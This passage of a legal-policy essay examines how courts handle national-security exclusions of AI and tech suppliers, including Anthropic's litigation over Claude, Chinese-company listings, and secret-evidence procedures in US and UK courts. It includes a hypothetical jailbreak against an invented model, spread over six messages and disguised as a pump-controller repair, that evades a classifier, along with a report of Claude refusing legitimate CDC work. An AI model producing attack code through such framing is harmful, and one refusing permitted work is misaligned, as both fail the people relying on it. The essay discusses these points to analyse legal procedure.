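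Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. As CCIA quotes her, she thought Congress had written the act against "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." She warned that under the majority's definition a contractor becomes a certain manipulator, and not merely a possible one, as soon as it is willing and able to enforce terms the department considers unreasonable. (The Clearinghouse's summary reports that she thought Anthropic *did* fit the definition. This must be a slip, because she would then have had no reason to dissent.)

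Her objection is strong. Software licenses routinely restrict what customers may do, and the words around "manipulate" in the act, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously," suggest something worse than restricting use through a license. The best argument for the majority is practical. A system that refuses an order during a battle fails the soldiers who depend on it, whatever its maker's motives.

### The facts in dispute

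The government's factual case changed during the litigation. On March 17 Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the four-page memorandum behind the section 3252 designation, declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it cannot reach a deployed model. A week later Michael filed a second declaration, which dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers wrote that the department's true concern was not real-time access but a "poisoned" future version.

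The lawyers also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Judge Lin concluded that only distrust set Anthropic apart, and that the distrust came mainly from the company's public statements. She therefore held that the designation was retaliation for protected speech.

The D.C. Circuit majority saw the same opacity as a reason to let the department act. At the argument in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," and Rao called it "a fundamental black box." This is a reasonable worry about AI in general, but it applies equally to the models the department would buy instead, so it can't explain why the department excluded Anthropic and not its competitors.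 To explain that, the department has to rely on Anthropic's restrictions or its own distrust of the company.

The government's lawyers repeatedly cited one incident that gives the worry some support. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency suspected malice. The incident shows that a Claude model can refuse legitimate government work, but it is little evidence about the versions Anthropic builds for national security customers, which the Defense Department tests on realistic tasks before use.

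Judge Lin also found fault with how the department reached its decision, and none of these faults takes any technical knowledge to see:

- Section 3252 requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none discussed any.
- The department's regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who wrote it instead, runs research and engineering and was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. He explained that his office had taken over such assessments after a reorganization.
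- Michael produced his memorandum one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.

Judge Lin took the government's haste and changing explanations as evidence that its stated reasons were a pretext. An outsider could check for both even if the reasons were classified, so long as the government disclosed the dates and the authors.

The practical results of the two rulings are compatible. Judge Lin struck down the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit let the department keep Claude out of its own supply chain. But the courts disagree on the Constitution. Anthropic made retaliation and due process claims in both cases. Judge Lin agreed with both claims, whereas the D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit in the act or the Constitution.

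The D.C. Circuit's ruling may not last. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending on November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

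### The argument for deference

Judges decide for themselves what a statute means, as both courts did here. On facts, they usually ask whether the record contains substantial evidence, meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the agency's conclusion, even if the judge would have reached a different one. They defer most on predictions about what a supplier or a foreign government might do. Engineers can test a claim that a model has a backdoor, but nobody can test today whether its maker will become untrustworthy next year. Between his two declarations, Michael moved from something like the first kind of claim toward the second, which made his case harder to refute.

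The first argument for deference is that defense officials know how their systems work in the field and what happens when one fails, and judges do not. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. But he accepts that the words "national security" cannot end judicial review.

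Officials earn deference by using their expertise, and the record contains little sign that they did so here. It has no technical explanation of how Anthropic might disable a deployed model, and the department's own security agency had already vetted and cleared the company. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta and another from former service secretaries and retired senior officers. These briefs make it harder to treat the department's view as the only expert opinion, though their number doesn't prove who was right.

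Another argument for deference is that people may die if a court wrongly lifts a restriction, whereas a company loses money if it wrongly upholds one. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly on April 8, when it refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains vital AI during a war.

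On this argument, restricting a model is worthwhile when the probability that the threat is real is greater than the cost of the restriction divided by the loss if it is real and nobody acts. If the restriction costs $2 billion and the disaster would cost $200 billion, any probability above 1 percent is enough. If officials also estimate the loss, they can make the required probability as small as they like by raising their estimate, and a judge who accepts it never has to look at the evidence.

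The argument still needs a real estimate of *p*, which evidence can help provide. If Anthropic cannot access a model after deployment, the probability that it will switch one off mid-battle is close to zero, however large the resulting disaster would be. Besides reducing one company's revenue, the restriction deprives the government of a tool that Hegseth himself credited with "exquisite capabilities" and will make other suppliers more cautious.

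A mistaken ruling in Anthropic's favor would also have done less harm than it sounds. Judge Lin did not order the department to use Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. The government replied that its ordinary purchasing powers would not let it exclude Anthropic as a subcontractor. Judge Lin answered that the memorandum had never raised this concern and that existing rules seem to cover risky subcontractors.

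The last argument for deference is that the Constitution makes the president and his officials responsible for defense, and voters can remove a president who does it badly but can't remove a federal judge. That is a good reason for judges not to choose the army's software, but a weaker reason for them not to enforce the conditions Congress attached to a power, since Congress is elected too. As Judge Lin noted, the Supreme Court has held that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role." The argument is also much weaker when the evidence is secret, because voters can only punish a bad decision if they can find out about it.

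### The lists of Chinese military companies

Judges have been deciding similar disputes about Chinese companies since 2021. In January of that year the Defense Department put Xiaomi, the phone maker, on a list of companies linked to China's military, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The department pointed mainly to Xiaomi's spending on 5G and AI and to an award that the Chinese state had given its founder. In March Judge Rudolph Contreras, of the federal trial court in Washington, blocked the listing because the evidence was too weak. He doubted that serious security interests were at stake, since the department had not used its listing power for about two decades. In May he blocked the listing of Luokung, a mapping company, and the department agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

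Those cases show that a judge can examine a security judgment and reject it, but they concerned an older law. Congress has since passed section 1260H of the defense authorization act for 2021, which lets the department list a company that contributes to China's defense industrial base while knowingly receiving state help through certain science and technology programs. Listed companies cannot contract with the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security.

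The government won its cases under this law in the trial court in 2025. In July, Judge Paul Friedman upheld the listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. According to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025), the evidence included an article suggesting a link between Hesai and a military electronics supplier. The department, blaming an administrative error, added the article to the record three weeks after Hesai asked for judgment, and Friedman accepted it. In September, he upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

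The D.C. Circuit partly reversed the DJI ruling on August 14, 2026, and reversed the Hesai ruling four days later. The DJI decision, Judge Garcia's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), shows how little evidence can be enough. A Chinese planning agency had recognized DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers," and a news article reported that these centers enjoy subsidies and tax breaks. The court found it reasonable for the department to infer that DJI was actually receiving them. DJI's lawyers denied this in their brief, but a lawyer's assertion is not evidence. In 2021, an official honor did not justify listing Xiaomi, but under the newer law, an official recognition that came with benefits supported a key finding against DJI. Much of the difference came from the wording of the statute, as in Anthropic's two cases.

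DJI also complained that the department had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen or Nissan, which it said were such centers too. The court rejected this argument. An agency has to explain itself when it departs from its own earlier position on a similar case, but it doesn't have to investigate every comparable company before acting against one. An AI developer's best argument may be that other models can do the same thing, as Anthropic's was after the June 2026 order. A court might well reject that argument if it is made as a complaint of unequal treatment, so the developer would do better to present the comparison as evidence that its model adds no danger.

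A company can present such evidence in time only if it knows what it is accused of. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), written by Judge Garcia, the D.C. Circuit held that listed companies have the same right to see and rebut unclassified evidence as in *Ralls*, and that they must be able to use it before a listing becomes final. The department argued that a warned company might hide its ties to the Chinese state by moving assets or concealing who owns it. Garcia answered that the government can postpone notice only if it shows a specific need to do so in that case. Hesai was publicly traded and already on the list, so it was hard to see what a warning would have changed.

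DJI lost its due process claim because its lawyers argued that the listing had largely shut the company out of its business, which was hard to believe of the market leader in drones. Hesai argued that the listing damaged its reputation and automatically disqualified it from federal contracts, and this was enough. A successful AI company would be wise to argue as Hesai did, and Judge Lin accepted similar reasoning for Anthropic.

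Hesai's victory changed little in practice. The court sent the matter back to the department but left the 2024 listing in place while officials corrected the procedure. By then the department had included Hesai again in a new list, published in June 2026. In October 2024, during Hesai's lawsuit, the department had also withdrawn its first listing and immediately issued another with additional grounds. Judge Lin did not leave the Pentagon designation in place, because she had found that it broke the statute itself as well as the required procedure.

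DJI did win on one point. The department had also found that DJI contributes to China's defense industrial base, but in the version DJI received, officials had blacked out the whole explanation except the heading. Friedman upheld the finding without opening the classified version, relying on the government lawyers' arguments and facts from elsewhere in the report. The D.C. Circuit held that he could not do this, because a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave (the *Chenery* principle, named after a 1940s Supreme Court case). The blacked-out reasons might have been unrelated to the facts the lawyers cited.

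A judge who defers must still find out what the agency decided and why, even when the only explanation is classified. The D.C. Circuit sent DJI's case back to the trial court, which may now read the classified report and decide whether DJI or its lawyers can have any access to it.

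## Evidence seen only by the judge, and the summary owed to the company

If the trial judge in DJI's case reads the classified report without DJI's lawyers, only the government can explain it to him. American courts have received secret evidence this way for decades. For suppliers of information technology, including cloud services, Congress set out the procedure in the 2018 act at issue in the D.C. Circuit's Anthropic ruling.

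### From the notice to the sealed file

Under section 4713 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code, an agency's chief purchasing and information officers first make a written recommendation to exclude a supplier, which may be classified. The agency then sends the supplier a notice that must include the information behind the recommendation, but only as far as national security and law enforcement interests allow. The supplier has 30 days to reply. The agency head then makes a written decision, which may also be classified.

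An agency head who finds an urgent national security interest can decide first and hear from the supplier afterwards. Hegseth used these shortened procedures against Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company received only a notice at first, on March 4.

A supplier that wants to fight has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. Section 1327 sets out what happens to the evidence:

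1. The government files the administrative record, which consists of the information the official relied on. A test result that officials ignored may therefore never reach the judges.
2. The supplier receives the unclassified part, except for anything that a privilege or another statute protects.
3. The judges alone receive the classified part. They also receive, on the same terms, certain transport security information, privileged law enforcement information, the products of foreign intelligence surveillance, and anything else that a legal privilege or protection covers.
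4. All of this stays under seal, even where the judges cite it in their decision. "In no event" may the supplier or the public have it.
5. When the case is over, the court returns the record and every copy to the government.

The third step covers a good deal of unclassified evidence that is withheld, such as a memo protected by executive privilege, so it narrows the right that Ralls won. The test for overturning a decision also favors the government. Judges must set aside an exclusion that lacks substantial support in the whole record "or in classified information submitted to the court." A court could therefore uphold a decision with a weak public justification if the classified evidence is strong.

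A much shorter rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) adopted, would apply to a case about the June 2026 order. It lets the government submit classified information ex parte and in camera whenever a court reviews an export-control decision. Like the Commerce Department's other rule, it gives nobody a right to review. But it doesn't say that *only* the judge may see the material, which gives a judge more freedom to order a summary.

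### The TikTok and China Telecom cases

In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, until January 19, 2025 to sell the app's US business or see it banned. Challenges to the law went straight to the D.C. Circuit, so no trial judge made factual findings first. The government defended the law with a brief and declarations from intelligence, FBI and Justice Department officials, but blacked out much of both. TikTok said that more than 15 percent of the brief and 30 percent of the evidence were secret, according to Shepardson of Reuters.

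In the TikTok case, the government kept the most important parts of its argument secret. Berman and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The TikTok Case Will Be Determined by What's Behind the Government's Black Lines*, found that it had redacted nearly half of its section on the national security threat. Often they could not tell, even in general terms, what the hidden evidence was supposed to prove. The Justice Department said it wanted to litigate "in public to the greatest extent possible," according to OPB's *TikTok fights for survival in latest filing as ban approaches* (2024).

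TikTok said it had found errors in the part of the government's filings it could read, and argued that the secret part should not be trusted either. It disputed claims that a Chinese company owned it, that it collected users' precise locations, and that its recommendation engine was in China. If the court would not reject the secret filings, TikTok wanted it to appoint a special master, a trial judge who would read them, assess the need for secrecy and recommend protections for the company. The government preferred that only the appeals judges read them, according to Michigan Public's *Court to decide who can see secret evidence U.S. has filed against TikTok* (2024).

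In December 2024 the D.C. Circuit accepted the classified filings but ruled for the government on the public ones alone, so it dismissed the request for a special master as moot. The court agreed with TikTok that the recommendation engine sat in a cloud run by the American company Oracle. But it thought the government's description was close enough, because ByteDance staff, some of them in China, still wrote the engine's code. It treated most of the other disagreements, such as whether Oracle could review the source code well enough, as disputes about judgment, not fact. It added that TikTok would have lost even if it had been right about every supposed fact.

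An AI developer should worry more about the distinction between fact and judgment than about the blacked-out pages. A company can use evidence to win a factual dispute, such as whether a jailbreak also works on a rival's model. But whether a safety classifier is good enough sounds like a question of judgment, and a court following the TikTok ruling could leave it to the agency however many test results the developer produced.

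The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on January 17, 2025, a week after hearing argument. It said in a footnote that it had not used the classified evidence either. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had not considered that evidence, because secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns." He thought there might be a fair way to handle it and suggested that Congress, or the committee that drafts federal court rules, look for one.

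The China Telecom case had gone the same way two years earlier. In November 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) revoked the right of China Telecom's US subsidiary to operate telephone and data lines, partly on classified evidence from foreign intelligence surveillance. The company had filed a 72-page brief with 15 exhibits and later 62 more pages of argument, but the FCC refused it a live hearing. In *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), Judge Edwards held for the D.C. Circuit that the written procedure was enough and gave the classified evidence no weight. He didn't need it because the company had not disputed that the Chinese state ultimately owned it or that its equipment could reroute American traffic through China.

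In a separate case, a trial judge had ruled that the government collected the surveillance evidence lawfully and did not have to show it to China Telecom. The D.C. Circuit vacated that ruling as moot in *USA v. China Telecom (Americas) Corporation* (2022), which leaves both questions open. A supplier excluded under section 4713 would not get even this separate hearing, because Congress exempted those cases from the surveillance law's usual provisions on notice and suppression.

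Neither case shows a judge testing secret evidence, because in both the government had a public case strong enough to win without it. This gives companies some protection, since agencies that want to be safe on appeal have a reason to build an unclassified case. The FCC maintained throughout that its unclassified case was sufficient by itself. But nobody outside the court can check whether judges who have read a secret file ignored it when deciding, and courts do sometimes rely on such files. When Twitter sought to publish more about the surveillance orders it received, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against it. Berman and Rozenshtein quote the court's admission that part of its analysis "depends principally on the knowledge we gleaned" from classified material.

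### What the company must still receive

The right to see the unclassified evidence comes from *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001). The State Department had listed the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, as a foreign terrorist organization, along with the National Council, which it considered the same group under another name. A listing freezes a group's money in American banks and makes it a crime to support the group. Judge Sentelle described a procedure in which the group never sees the classified material and can't comment on any of the evidence before the department decides.

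The judges did read the classified file, but one exchange shows how little this can help a party that hasn't seen it. The Council was listed in 1999 but not in 1997, and it argued that the only new evidence was an FBI agent's secondhand statement about fundraising. This was a good argument if true, but Sentelle answered that the court could "neither confirm nor deny" it. He upheld the finding that the two groups were one, since the judges' only job was to decide whether the Secretary of State had enough information "on the face of things."

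But the groups won on due process. The Council's office in Washington's National Press Building and its claim to a small bank account gave it enough presence in the country to have constitutional rights. The court required the State Department to warn such groups, show them the unclassified evidence and accept a written answer, ordinarily before listing them. It left the existing listings in force in the meantime.

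The right has been slow to help anyone much. The D.C. Circuit (2003) rejected another petition from the People's Mojahedin, finding that the State Department had by then satisfied the Constitution. The group won again in 2010 because the department had given it the unclassified evidence only after refusing to take it off the list. Courthouse News reports that the group said it had renounced violence in 2001 and that Britain and the European Union had already delisted it. The State Department removed it from the list in 2012, eleven years after the first ruling.

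*Ralls* extended the same protection to a company's investment, again only for unclassified evidence. Ralls and the government settled in 2015, so no court decided whether the evidence justified making the company sell its wind farms.

A company gets little from this rule if the agency's real reasons are all classified. The Ninth Circuit faced that problem in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012). The Treasury had frozen an Oregon charity's assets in 2004 and then designated it as a supporter of terrorism. It told the charity only one of its three reasons, so the charity had to guess at the rest and guessed partly wrong. The judges accepted that the Treasury could rely on classified evidence, but said it should have tried to reduce the unfairness, for instance by writing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the file. They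 reasoned that neither step had to endanger security, since an unclassified summary contains no secrets and the government already trusts cleared lawyers with classified information.

The Ninth Circuit's rule requires the government to try to provide a summary, case by case, but allows that one might sometimes be impossible. British law goes further in some cases and gives the excluded party a right to a gist, a summary detailed enough to answer. The charity still lost in the Ninth Circuit. The judges read the classified file themselves and concluded that a fair procedure would not have changed the outcome, so the Treasury's error was harmless. That reasoning is hard to accept, because the judges decided that the charity's answer would have made no difference without having heard its answer to the secret evidence. The D.C. Circuit refused to make that kind of guess in 2001, which seems the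 better approach.

Still, the duty has had effects beyond the charity. Koppuzha (2017) describes a ruling by a court in Oregon that required the government to tell people they were on the No-Fly List and why, but not to give them a hearing.

An AI company may not be able to rely on the Ninth Circuit's rule in *Al Haramain*. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear a challenge under section 4713, and it has not adopted that rule. In an export-control case, the company must choose between Washington, where its arguments about the statute are more likely to be heard, and California, where it has a stronger claim to a summary.

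### Three summaries of one jailbreak

How much a summary helps depends on how specific it is. Suppose that an agency restricts an invented model called Heron because of a jailbreak, and a judge orders it to summarize its secret evidence for the developer. The agency would probably start with something like this:

> Officials have reliable information that users can bypass Heron's safeguards and that foreign adversaries may try to do so. The department considers the risk unacceptable.

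If the judge objected, it might offer this instead:

> In May a government laboratory tried one method 200 times on Heron 3.1 with its public safeguards on. In 140 attempts Heron wrote working attack code for software that controls industrial machinery. Two rival models did so 3 and 5 times on the same tasks. A foreign group knows the method.

Or it could tell the developer nearly everything:

> The user presents the attack as a repair job on a particular water-pump controller and spreads it over six messages, none of which the safety classifier flags. Members of a foreign group discussed the method in a private chat on May 9 and tried it from these four Heron accounts on May 11.

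The developer has to respond to four premises: that the behavior is real and repeatable, that it gives users an advantage, that serious harm is likely, and that the restriction is appropriate.

| Summary | Real and repeatable? | Advantage? | Likely harm? | Does the restriction fit? | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Can only deny it | No answer possible | No answer possible | Can object to the order's breadth | Almost nothing, since attackers assume that bypasses exist |
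| Middling | Can test Heron on industrial software and dispute the 70 percent rate | Can ask which rivals the laboratory tested, and test others | Can look for suspicious accounts, without knowing whose | Can offer to block this type of request | Where Heron is weak, and that a search will pay off |
| Specific | Can repeat the attack and block it | Can try the exact method on any model | Can check what the four accounts did | Can offer to close the accounts and block the method | The whole attack, and the fact that somebody reads the group's chat |

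The middle version is worth more to an AI developer than it would be to most accused parties, because some of the evidence may be on the developer's own servers. Its engineers could search the May logs for industrial control code, find the laboratory's 140 successes and work out the method from them. An attacker with the same summary would have to find it by trial and error. (This only works if the developer still has its logs and the laboratory used the public service, not a private copy of the model.)

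A judge could use the numbers without understanding the attack. If the developer repeated the test and Heron wrote attack code in only 12 of 200 attempts, the rate would be 6 percent instead of 70. Chance typically moves a rate of 70 percent by only about three points in 200 attempts, so the two sides must have tested different things, perhaps different versions of the model. The judge could then ask what differed between the tests.

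The agency could also choose a different level of detail for each premise. It could publish the success rate and the comparison, give the method to the developer's engineers in confidence, and name the four accounts without saying how it found them. The developer could then use the account names to check the harm premise while the chat stayed secret. Some risk would remain, because a group member who lost an account might suspect that someone had been reading the chat.

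### When secrecy removes the evidence

In all these cases the government wanted the judge to use its secret evidence. When it wants nobody to use the evidence, it can claim the state secrets privilege. If the judge accepts the claim, neither side can use the evidence, and what remains may be too little for the case to continue. The Federal Judicial Center's *Keeping Government Secrets*, a guide for judges, treats the privilege separately from procedures such as ex parte review and protective orders, which keep the evidence in the case but limit who sees it.

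The leading case is *United States v. Reynolds*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1953. In 1948 a B-29 bomber on a flight to test secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed in Georgia. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers, whose widows sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report and the surviving crew's statements. The trial judge asked to read them in private, and when the Air Force refused that too, he ruled for the widows.

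The Supreme Court reversed his decision by six votes to three without reading the report. It held that a judge should accept the privilege if satisfied there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. The more a party needs the evidence, the harder the judge should press the government, but the judge need not always read the document. The Court thought the widows could manage without the report because the Air Force had offered to let the surviving crew testify. The widows settled for $170,000, less than the trial judge had awarded.

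The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers came across it. It showed that the Air Force had failed to install heat shields that its own technical orders required to prevent engine fires, which was the evidence of negligence the widows had been looking for. It described no secret equipment in any useful detail.

The families tried to reopen the case, arguing that the Air Force had deceived the Court, but a federal appeals court refused in 2005. It thought the Air Force's original statements could also have meant that the report would reveal how a B-29 worked, which might have been worth protecting while the bomber was still in service. That may be right, so the case doesn't prove officials lied. But a judge who spent an hour reading the report in 1950 would have seen that most of it concerned an engine fire, and could have given the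 widows the part about the heat shields.

The privilege can also work against the government. After the Navy canceled a contract for a stealth bomber, the A-12, it demanded more than a billion dollars back from the two manufacturers. They argued that officials had withheld stealth technology needed for the work, but the privilege kept the courts from examining that defense. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy could not recover the money in court and the manufacturers could not collect what they said the Navy owed them.

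The government is most likely to invoke the privilege against an AI company that sues for damages or asks for evidence the agency did not rely on, such as an unfavorable comparison with other models. It can do so in supply chain cases because section 1327 of the U.S. Code preserves every privilege the government would otherwise have.

### Can a judge alone do the job?

Ex parte review, in which only the judge sees the secret evidence, is the quickest of the available checks and probably the safest for the secret. Federal judges have life tenure and nothing to gain from the agency's success, and they already handle classified papers. The *Classified Information Guidelines* of the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government, provide for a case to be reassigned if the judge lacks the right clearance. Other checks take longer. Berman and Rozenshtein warned that a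 special master in the TikTok case would cause considerable delay and probably force the court to suspend the law in the meantime, though they thought this might be worthwhile.

A judge reading alone can also catch many problems, including faults of timing and procedure like those Judge Lin found in the Pentagon designation. In the Heron case, a judge could ask how many times the laboratory ran the attack, on which version of the model, and which other models it tried. If the agency had tried no other models, it would have no evidence that this one gave attackers an advantage over the others, and the judge would know that without an expert.

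A judge alone will have trouble testing the agency's answers. If the agency says that two rivals failed the same tasks, somebody who knows the field would ask whether the testers had tuned the prompts to Heron, whether the rivals' own safeguards had blocked the requests, and whether a user could have got the same code from an ordinary hacking tool. A judge might think of one of these questions, but would then have to accept the agency's reply. Before hearing Anthropic's case, which was argued in the open, the D.C. Circuit told both sides to explain whether and how the company could affect its models after delivery. With a classified record, the judges could still have asked, but the company would have had to answer without knowing what the department had told them.

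Judges do not always read the secret evidence available to them. The Supreme Court chose not to in *Reynolds*, and the trial judge in DJI's case upheld a finding without opening the classified version. When judges do read the file, they need only find enough evidence to support the agency, and a one-sided file usually has that much because the agency wrote it.

Secret evidence also hurts other companies, because they can't learn from a ruling based on a sealed file what kind of proof an agency needs, as they could from a public ruling. Berman and Rozenshtein made this point about platforms with foreign owners, but it applies at least as well to AI models. Several developers may have the same weakness at the same time, and a judge who has found that one jailbreak justifies a restriction may not be able to tell the others what it was.

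## Cleared lawyers and special advocates in closed hearings

A judge reviewing secret evidence would do better with a lawyer there to challenge the government, and courts have provided one in two ways. Cleared counsel are the company's own lawyers, who get a security clearance and read the secret evidence. They go on working for the company but may not repeat what they read. A special advocate is a cleared lawyer whom the state appoints to represent the company's interests at a closed hearing, which the company, its usual lawyers and the public may not attend. After reading the evidence, a special advocate usually can't speak to the company without permission. American courts have mostly relied on cleared counsel, and British courts on special advocates.

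### Cleared counsel in American courts

The longest test of cleared counsel was at Guantánamo Bay. The Supreme Court ruled in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) that the prisoners there could challenge their detention in federal court. Judge Thomas Hogan in Washington then issued a protective order that covered most of their cases. A prisoner's lawyer had to obtain a clearance, sign a secrecy agreement and read the classified evidence in a secure office near Washington. The lawyer could not pass any of it to the client unless it had come from the client. The lawyer's notes of conversations with the client also counted as classified until a government review team, separate from the officials fighting the case, had checked them.

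In *Al Odah v. United States* (2009), the D.C. Circuit told trial judges when to order this kind of access. The evidence must be material, and the lawyer's access to it must be necessary for the court to review the detention properly. A judge therefore makes the need-to-know decision, which the classification rules normally leave to officials.

The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 gives criminal defendants stronger protection. Congress passed it to stop defendants from escaping prosecution by threatening to reveal secrets at trial. The government can ask the judge to approve a substitute for a secret document, such as a redacted copy, a summary, or a statement admitting the facts the document would tend to prove. If the defendant wants to use the secret at trial, the substitute must give him "substantially the same ability" to defend himself as the secret would. If no substitute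 is good enough and the Attorney General still refuses to disclose the secret, the judge can strike a witness's testimony or dismiss the charge.

The act doesn't apply to civil cases, so an AI company suing an agency can't force that choice on the government. Substitution would still suit disputes about models well. For example, an agency might admit that three rival models also completed the task, without revealing what the task was.

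Civil courts have had to devise their own procedures for handling secret evidence. In February 2006 the Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while it investigated whether the charity was funding Hamas. Judge James Carr ruled in *KindHearts v. Geithner* (2009) that the freeze violated the charity's constitutional rights, partly because the Treasury had not told it enough about the case against it. In 2010 he ruled that the government should declassify or summarize as much of its evidence as it could, and that if this was not enough, the charity's lawyers could get clearances and read the rest in private. The Ninth Circuit endorsed a similar approach for the Al Haramain charity in 2012. The KindHearts case settled, so it never showed whether a cleared lawyer could have changed the Treasury's decision.

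The best evidence for giving the other side's lawyers access is *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*. In January 2005, police arrested Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, as she tried to board a flight in San Francisco, because her name was on the No-Fly List. She sued, and the government fought the case for years, partly by claiming the state secrets privilege. Her lawyers had approval to see some restricted but unclassified security material, and in 2013 they questioned under oath the FBI agent who had put her name forward. The form he used told agents to mark the lists a person should *not* be on, but he had marked the lists he wanted her on. He left the No-Fly List unmarked, which put her on it by mistake. He learned of the mistake during that questioning, almost nine years after making it. Judge William Alsup ruled for Ibrahim in January 2014 after a trial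 held partly behind closed doors.

The error did not involve an informant or a foreign government, and officials had the form all along. Finding it took a lawyer who had reason to doubt the form and could question the person who had filled it in. In a dispute over a model, the equivalent person is whoever ran the test.

### Britain's special advocates

Britain introduced special advocates after losing a case at the European Court of Human Rights. Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist whom ministers wanted to deport to India as a security threat, had been in detention since 1990. A panel of advisers considered the secret evidence, but he had no lawyer before the panel and received only an outline of the grounds. In *Chahal v. United Kingdom* (1996) the court held that this was not a proper judicial check. It pointed to Canada, where a cleared lawyer could question witnesses in the applicant's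 absence. Parliament responded in 1997 by creating special advocates and the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a court for such cases.

Chamberlain (2026), in the High Court judgment *Al-Libi v Home Office*, recalls that some foreign terrorism suspects held without trial under a 2001 law did not want special advocates and refused to take part in some early cases. The government's law officers appointed the advocates and also advised the ministers who were detaining the suspects. In 2005 a parliamentary committee proposed that excluded parties should choose their advocates from a list of cleared lawyers, and they have nearly always done so since. In 2006 the government set up a support office for the advocates, which is part of its legal department but is supposed to work independently.

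For years closed hearings were allowed only where a statute provided for them. Tomkins, in *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom*, lists two other ways of handling sensitive evidence in civil disputes. One is the secret hearings of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies. The other is public interest immunity, which, like the American state secrets privilege, keeps the evidence out of the case for both sides. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled in *Al Rawi v Security Service* that judges could not hold a closed hearing in an ordinary damages claim unless Parliament allowed it. The Justice and Security Act 2013 then allowed closed hearings in civil cases in the High Court and above.

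Ministers had complained that they were paying to settle claims they might have won, because they could not use their own evidence. According to the UK government's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, they presented the choice as a closed hearing or "no justice at all." That argument is fair when a former prisoner sues over torture, since excluding the evidence could defeat his claim as easily as the government's defense. It is much weaker when a company challenges an order against its product, because the government usually needs the secret evidence to justify the order, so excluding it would help the company.

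### When the company must get a gist

The leading case on the gist is *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*, which Britain's highest court decided in 2009. It concerned control orders, which kept terrorism suspects at home for much of the day. The judges held that a suspect must learn enough about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions, even if telling him harms national security. The government may withhold sources and details, but it can't win a case that depends decisively on secret evidence if it discloses only general assertions. Ministers revoked AF's control order instead of telling him more.

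This is more than an American company can expect, since even the Ninth Circuit requires only that the government try to write a summary. But the right doesn't apply everywhere. 11KBW's *R (C3) v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* reports that in January 2026 the High Court refused an *AF (No 3)* gist to a British woman in Syria who had sought consular help, because the right to a fair hearing did not apply to such decisions.

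In March 2026 Chamberlain refused an *AF (No 3)* gist to Fahad Ansari, a solicitor who had acted for Hamas in its attempt to get off Britain's list of banned groups. Police had seized Ansari's phone at the border and copied it. *Policing Disclosure* (Tan, 2026) explains that Chamberlain refused because the police had made no allegation that changed Ansari's legal position, and Ansari would have full protections if anyone prosecuted him. Chamberlain also rejected an intermediate gist for less serious cases. If the *AF (No 3)* gist is the least a person needs to mount an effective challenge, he reasoned, a smaller one would damage security and still leave that person unable to answer. Ansari is going to the Court of Appeal, according to the campaign group CAGE's *Fahad Ansari goes to Court of Appeal* (2026).

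Under this reasoning, almost everything depends on which side of the line a case falls. Courts have put detention and asset freezes on one side, and employment vetting and phone seizures on the other. An order against a model looks more like an asset freeze, because it imposes obligations on the developer and may carry criminal penalties. No English judge has settled which side applies even to a company that has to sell a business.

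### Two forced sales

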